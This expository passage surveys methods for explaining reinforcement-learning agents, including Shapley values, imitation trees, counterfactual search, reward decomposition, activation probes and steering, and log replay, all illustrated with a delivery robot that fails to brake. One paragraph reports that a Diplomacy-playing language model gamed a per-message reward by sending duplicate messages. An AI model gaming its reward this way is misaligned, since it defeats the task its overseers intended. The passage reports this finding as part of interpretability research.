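To explain an action, SVERL averages the action's probability over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features. The average probability that our robot brakes is 1/2 when no features are known. It stays at 1/2 if we know only that the distance is 3 metres, falls to 1/3 if we know only that the robot is late, and falls to 0 if we know both. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, distance contributes −0.17 and lateness −0.33. Lateness now ranks first because 3 metres is a typical distance, so we learn little from it alone.

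The other two targets, the achieved return and the critic's prediction, add information about consequences. Suppose braking at 3 metres would have given a return of −3 because of the delay, while driving on gave −12. To explain the achieved return, SVERL has the agent act on partial information in this state and normally in all others. Lateness then contributes −3 and distance −1.5, so knowing that it was late lowered the robot's return. Suppose also that the critic predicted −2 whenever the robot was late and −1 whenever it was on time. Lateness then contributes −0.5 to the prediction and distance contributes nothing, which shows that the critic's prediction did not depend on how close the bicycle was.

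Averaging over visited states avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. Suppose the robot's observation also includes a warning lamp that is on whenever the delivery is late, and the network doesn't use it. The lamp is as informative as the lateness, so the two split the credit equally, at −0.14 each. Distance now scores −0.22 and ranks first, although the robot's behaviour has not changed.

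The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows as $2^n$ times the number of states, where $n$ is the number of features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the agent's behaviour from any subset of features and a second to estimate the Shapley values. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. For probabilities, that allows typical errors of up to 0.1, which could be as large as a feature's whole contribution.

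In the largest version of the game, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the exact formula would require around $10^{22}$ terms. The two networks needed about 1.9 million training updates in total, roughly as many as in a version with 24 features. In the small game, replacing the first network with single sampled states halved the training time and improved accuracy. But the researchers could not check the results against exact values in the large games. The second network's low training loss there shows only that it agrees with the first network, which may be wrong. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

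### Simpler substitute policies

Another approach is to train a simple policy to imitate the agent, then read that policy. VIPER does this with a decision tree. It repeatedly records the agent's choice of action in the states that the tree reaches, so that the tree also learns to recover from its own mistakes. A tree for our robot could need only three tests: whether the obstacle is within 2 metres, whether it is within 4 metres, and whether the delivery is late.

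However, an accurate tree could leave out the third question. If the robot is late in only 3% of recorded steps, and a third of those occur at 3 metres, a tree that doesn't test for lateness would match the robot's decisions in 99% of steps but get the decision that caused the accident wrong.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, try to concentrate the imitation on decisions that matter. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, trains a linear policy $\pi_\theta$ on recorded states to increase

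$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)-\eta\sum_a\bigl(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the original policy, $A$ is its estimated advantage and $\eta$ sets the importance of matching its probabilities. The first term penalises errors more when the original critic considers them costly. Unlike VIPER, the algorithm doesn't need to keep consulting the original agent.

In a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect, the advantage term raised the linear policy's average return and made it more consistent. In a task where a car must build momentum to leave a valley, plain imitation was enough. For a simulated trading agent, a standard importance measure marked most of the original model's inputs as important, but the linear policy revealed a simple rule: buy when the volume of the best bids exceeds that of the best offers, and sell when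 it is lower. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

These comparisons measure returns, so they do not show how often the linear policy chooses the same action as the original. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. In its simplified form, the penalty for differences between the two policies has a factor of $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma)^3)$, which is 495,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is useful only if the policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in total at every state.

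The robot's critic predicts −3 for braking and −2 for driving on, so EXPLAIN would treat braking at 3 metres as a small mistake of 1 unit, when braking is actually better by 9. Advantage weighting therefore cannot be relied on to preserve the decisions that the critic misjudged, and those may be the ones an engineer most needs to see.

### Counterfactuals and robustness regions

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) needs only to query the policy. The analyst describes each state by a list of factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each categorical factor that differs. The program starts from the state under examination, visits the states one unit away, and keeps expanding for as long as the policy chooses the same action. The connected set of states with that action is the robustness region. The nearest states with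 a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

If two metres count as one unit, the robustness region for our robot contains three states: late at 3 metres, late at 5 metres, and on time at 5 metres. The two minimal counterfactuals are that the robot would have braked if it had been on time, or if it had been two metres closer. The first gives the engineer the missing fact without a critic or any training. But the search does not show whether braking would have prevented the collision.

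The result also depends on the units. If the engineer records distance in steps of 10 centimetres, the robot must be 11 steps closer before it brakes, while a one-unit change in lateness is still enough. Changing lateness is then the only minimal counterfactual.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. When the taxi was beside its passenger, the trained policy chose "pick up", and its robustness region contained only three states. They differed only in the passenger's destination, which should not affect a pickup. At a position where the taxi had to drive south, a half-trained policy chose the wrong direction, and its region contained one state. The region grew to 125 states, a quarter of all the states in the game, when the policy was fully trained.

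The size of a region is hard to interpret without knowing the task. The researchers treat the three-state region as evidence of precision, because a taxi can pick up a passenger only in the right place. In a gridworld, they treat a two-state region around "move forward" as evidence of fragility. A large region could mean that the policy generalises sensibly or that it ignores something important.

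The method is exact for the policy and the factors given to it. Exact search requires a lot of computation when the region is large, so Elashkin and Grumberg also provide a version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. They warn that the results are harder to interpret when the factors are raw pixels.

### Critical moments and summaries

All these methods assume that the engineer already knows which decision to examine. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) helps people find such decisions by making a short video of the agent's play from states where the critic's values for the best and worst actions differ most. For our robot, these values differ by only 1 at 3 metres, so the video could easily leave out the fatal decision. EDGE (2021) fits a separate model to predict an episode's final result, then identifies the steps that contributed most to the prediction. It doesn't depend on the agent's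 critic, but a step can predict a collision without causing it, as hard braking at 1 metre does.

For teams of agents, the order of events may matter more than any single moment. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises an episode as a diagram of completed tasks, each labelled with the agents that completed it. An arrow runs from one task to another only if the first must come before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent.

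The program uses the same diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. It looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates episodes where the task was completed from the rest, and distinguishes what must happen first from what may need to happen first. Some answers contain little information. In one example, the answer is that agents 2 and 4 complete task C if agent 2 completes C, agent 4 completes C and task A is complete, so two of the three conditions restate the question. In a warehouse simulation with 19 tasks, all 153 conditions were uncertain.

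Two user studies nevertheless found clear benefits. In the first, 20 people averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. In the second, 21 people predicted the team's behaviour much better with the new answers for all three kinds of question. The baseline answers left out uncertain conditions, so part of this difference may come from questions that the baseline gave people no basis for answering.

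The diagram would show that our robot went to the gate before making the delivery, which explains why it was late. Braking is not a task in the diagram, so the summary would not explain the collision.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition trains one critic for each kind of reward, so that $Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, and an analyst can compare two actions part by part. Suppose the robot's critic divides its prediction into delay and collisions. Braking scores −3 for delay and 0 for collisions, while driving on scores −1.5 and −0.5, or −2 in total. The true collision penalty was 10.5, so the comparison shows that the error is in the critic's collision prediction. It doesn't show which observation caused the error, and it requires the engineer to have recorded the two kinds of reward separately.

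Anderson and colleagues showed four groups reward charts, saliency maps, both or neither, and also looked at what each display helped people notice. The agent's critic predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when the agent attacked enemies, because the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random while exploring during training. Only eight participants noticed this mistake, and all had seen the reward charts. Saliency maps more often helped people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to being destroyed.

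Neither display made people reliably better at predicting the agent. People's accuracy did not improve over 14 decisions, and at three of them the group that saw both displays did worst. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. More information can therefore improve someone's general description of an agent while making a particular decision harder to predict.

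### Plans and concepts inside the network

An engineer could check whether the robot's network detected the bicycle by training a probe, usually a linear classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Steering the activations along the probe's direction can test whether it does.

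*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no explicit model of the game. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board image, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves. The predicted routes extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

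The researchers then tried to steer the agent towards a longer route in levels where it normally took a shorter one. For the agent's own path, interventions in the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. For a box's path, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The gap for boxes was much smaller in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

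In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar agent stored its plan in individual channels, so they could read it without training probes. Each channel is a grid that matches the board, and high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the stored values of 59 such channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. They also identified the weights that extend a plan from square to square. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

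These experiments revealed moves that the agent would make many steps later, whereas an input gradient concerns only the current output. They required a good guess about which concepts to look for, which is unusually easy to make in a board game. In our robot, a probe might show that the network had detected the bicycle at 3 metres. Steering the activations towards "on time" could then confirm that lateness prevented the braking. Neither experiment would show whether braking was the better action.

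With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They passed transcripts of its games through a different language model with a ready-made autoencoder of about 262,000 features, rather than examining the trained model's own activations. They then looked for features that became more or less common as the Diplomacy model trained. Another language model grouped similar features into hypotheses, such as "the agent increasingly plays the part of Napoleon".

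This revealed that the agent, which received a small reward for every message, had learned to send duplicates. It had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In a comparison of two training runs, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game began to distinguish the successful run from the unsuccessful one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Two runs are too few to tell how often such a warning would be right.

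Three experts rated the hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the games as the most helpful. But when 32 volunteers had to decide which of two passages came from later in training, only one of those hypotheses improved their accuracy. Several of the autoencoder's hypotheses improved accuracy, one by 52 percentage points, but another lowered it by 28 points. Each estimate is based on only about 15 responses.

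Yan and colleagues also put ten of the hypotheses into an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a $t$-value of 2.91 from ten games in each condition. If the published spreads are standard deviations, however, ten games per condition would give a $t$-value of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reported value would fit 20 games per condition.

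### Language models behind an interface

Many companies offer their language models only through an interface that takes and returns text, so outside analysts have no access to weights, activations or gradients. Yan and colleagues' method still works because it needs only transcripts. When a team of such agents fails, the main evidence is the log of messages, tool calls and results.

Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected error caused a failure, since the first visible error may be only a symptom. The analyst restores the situation just before a step, corrects that step, and lets the agents continue. If the team now succeeds, the step is a candidate for the cause. AgenTracer (2025) uses replay and deliberately inserted faults to label failed logs, then trains a language model to find the responsible agent and step without replaying everything. Who&When, a benchmark for this task,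 contains failed logs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one successful replay is weak evidence that a correction helped. Suppose the team succeeds in 2 of 10 replays without the correction and in 6 of 10 with it. If the correction had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. Running 20 replays for each step of a 30-step log takes 600 runs, and the analyst must be able to restore files, web pages and anything else that the agents changed.

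Replay can also find more than one cause. In the robot's case, correcting the dispatcher's instruction would have prevented the collision, because the robot would have been on time and braked at 3 metres. Making the robot brake at 3 metres despite the dispatcher's mistake would also have prevented it. An engineer who followed a rule of blaming the earliest decisive error would fix only the dispatcher, and the robot would still brake late whenever traffic delayed it.

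### Replacing or complementing gradients

When an agent has a few meaningful features, counterfactual search can replace input gradients for explaining a single action. It tests changes of realistic size and isn't affected by saturation. Our robot has only six possible states, so searching all of them takes six queries. An 84-by-84 game screen has 7,056 pixels and about 25 million pairs of pixels, so exhaustive search is impractical even for changes to two pixels at a time, while a gradient needs only one backward pass. Shapley values can replace gradients when the question is how much a feature contributed, if the engineer watches for redundant features. When an agent is accessible only through an interface, the engineer can't differentiate it and has to use replay instead of gradients.

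The remaining methods work better alongside gradients. An engineer can use a summary or log to find the decision to examine, and steering to test whether the network uses a feature found with a gradient. A substitute policy can suggest a rule, which the engineer should then check on the original agent at the moment of failure.

Reward decomposition also makes the critic's gradients easier to interpret, because the engineer can differentiate each part of the prediction separately. As the robot approaches a bicycle, the derivative of its predicted collision penalty with respect to distance is zero, which is a clear sign that the critic is faulty. The derivative of the total prediction could have hidden this fault, because it would also include any effect of distance on the expected delay.
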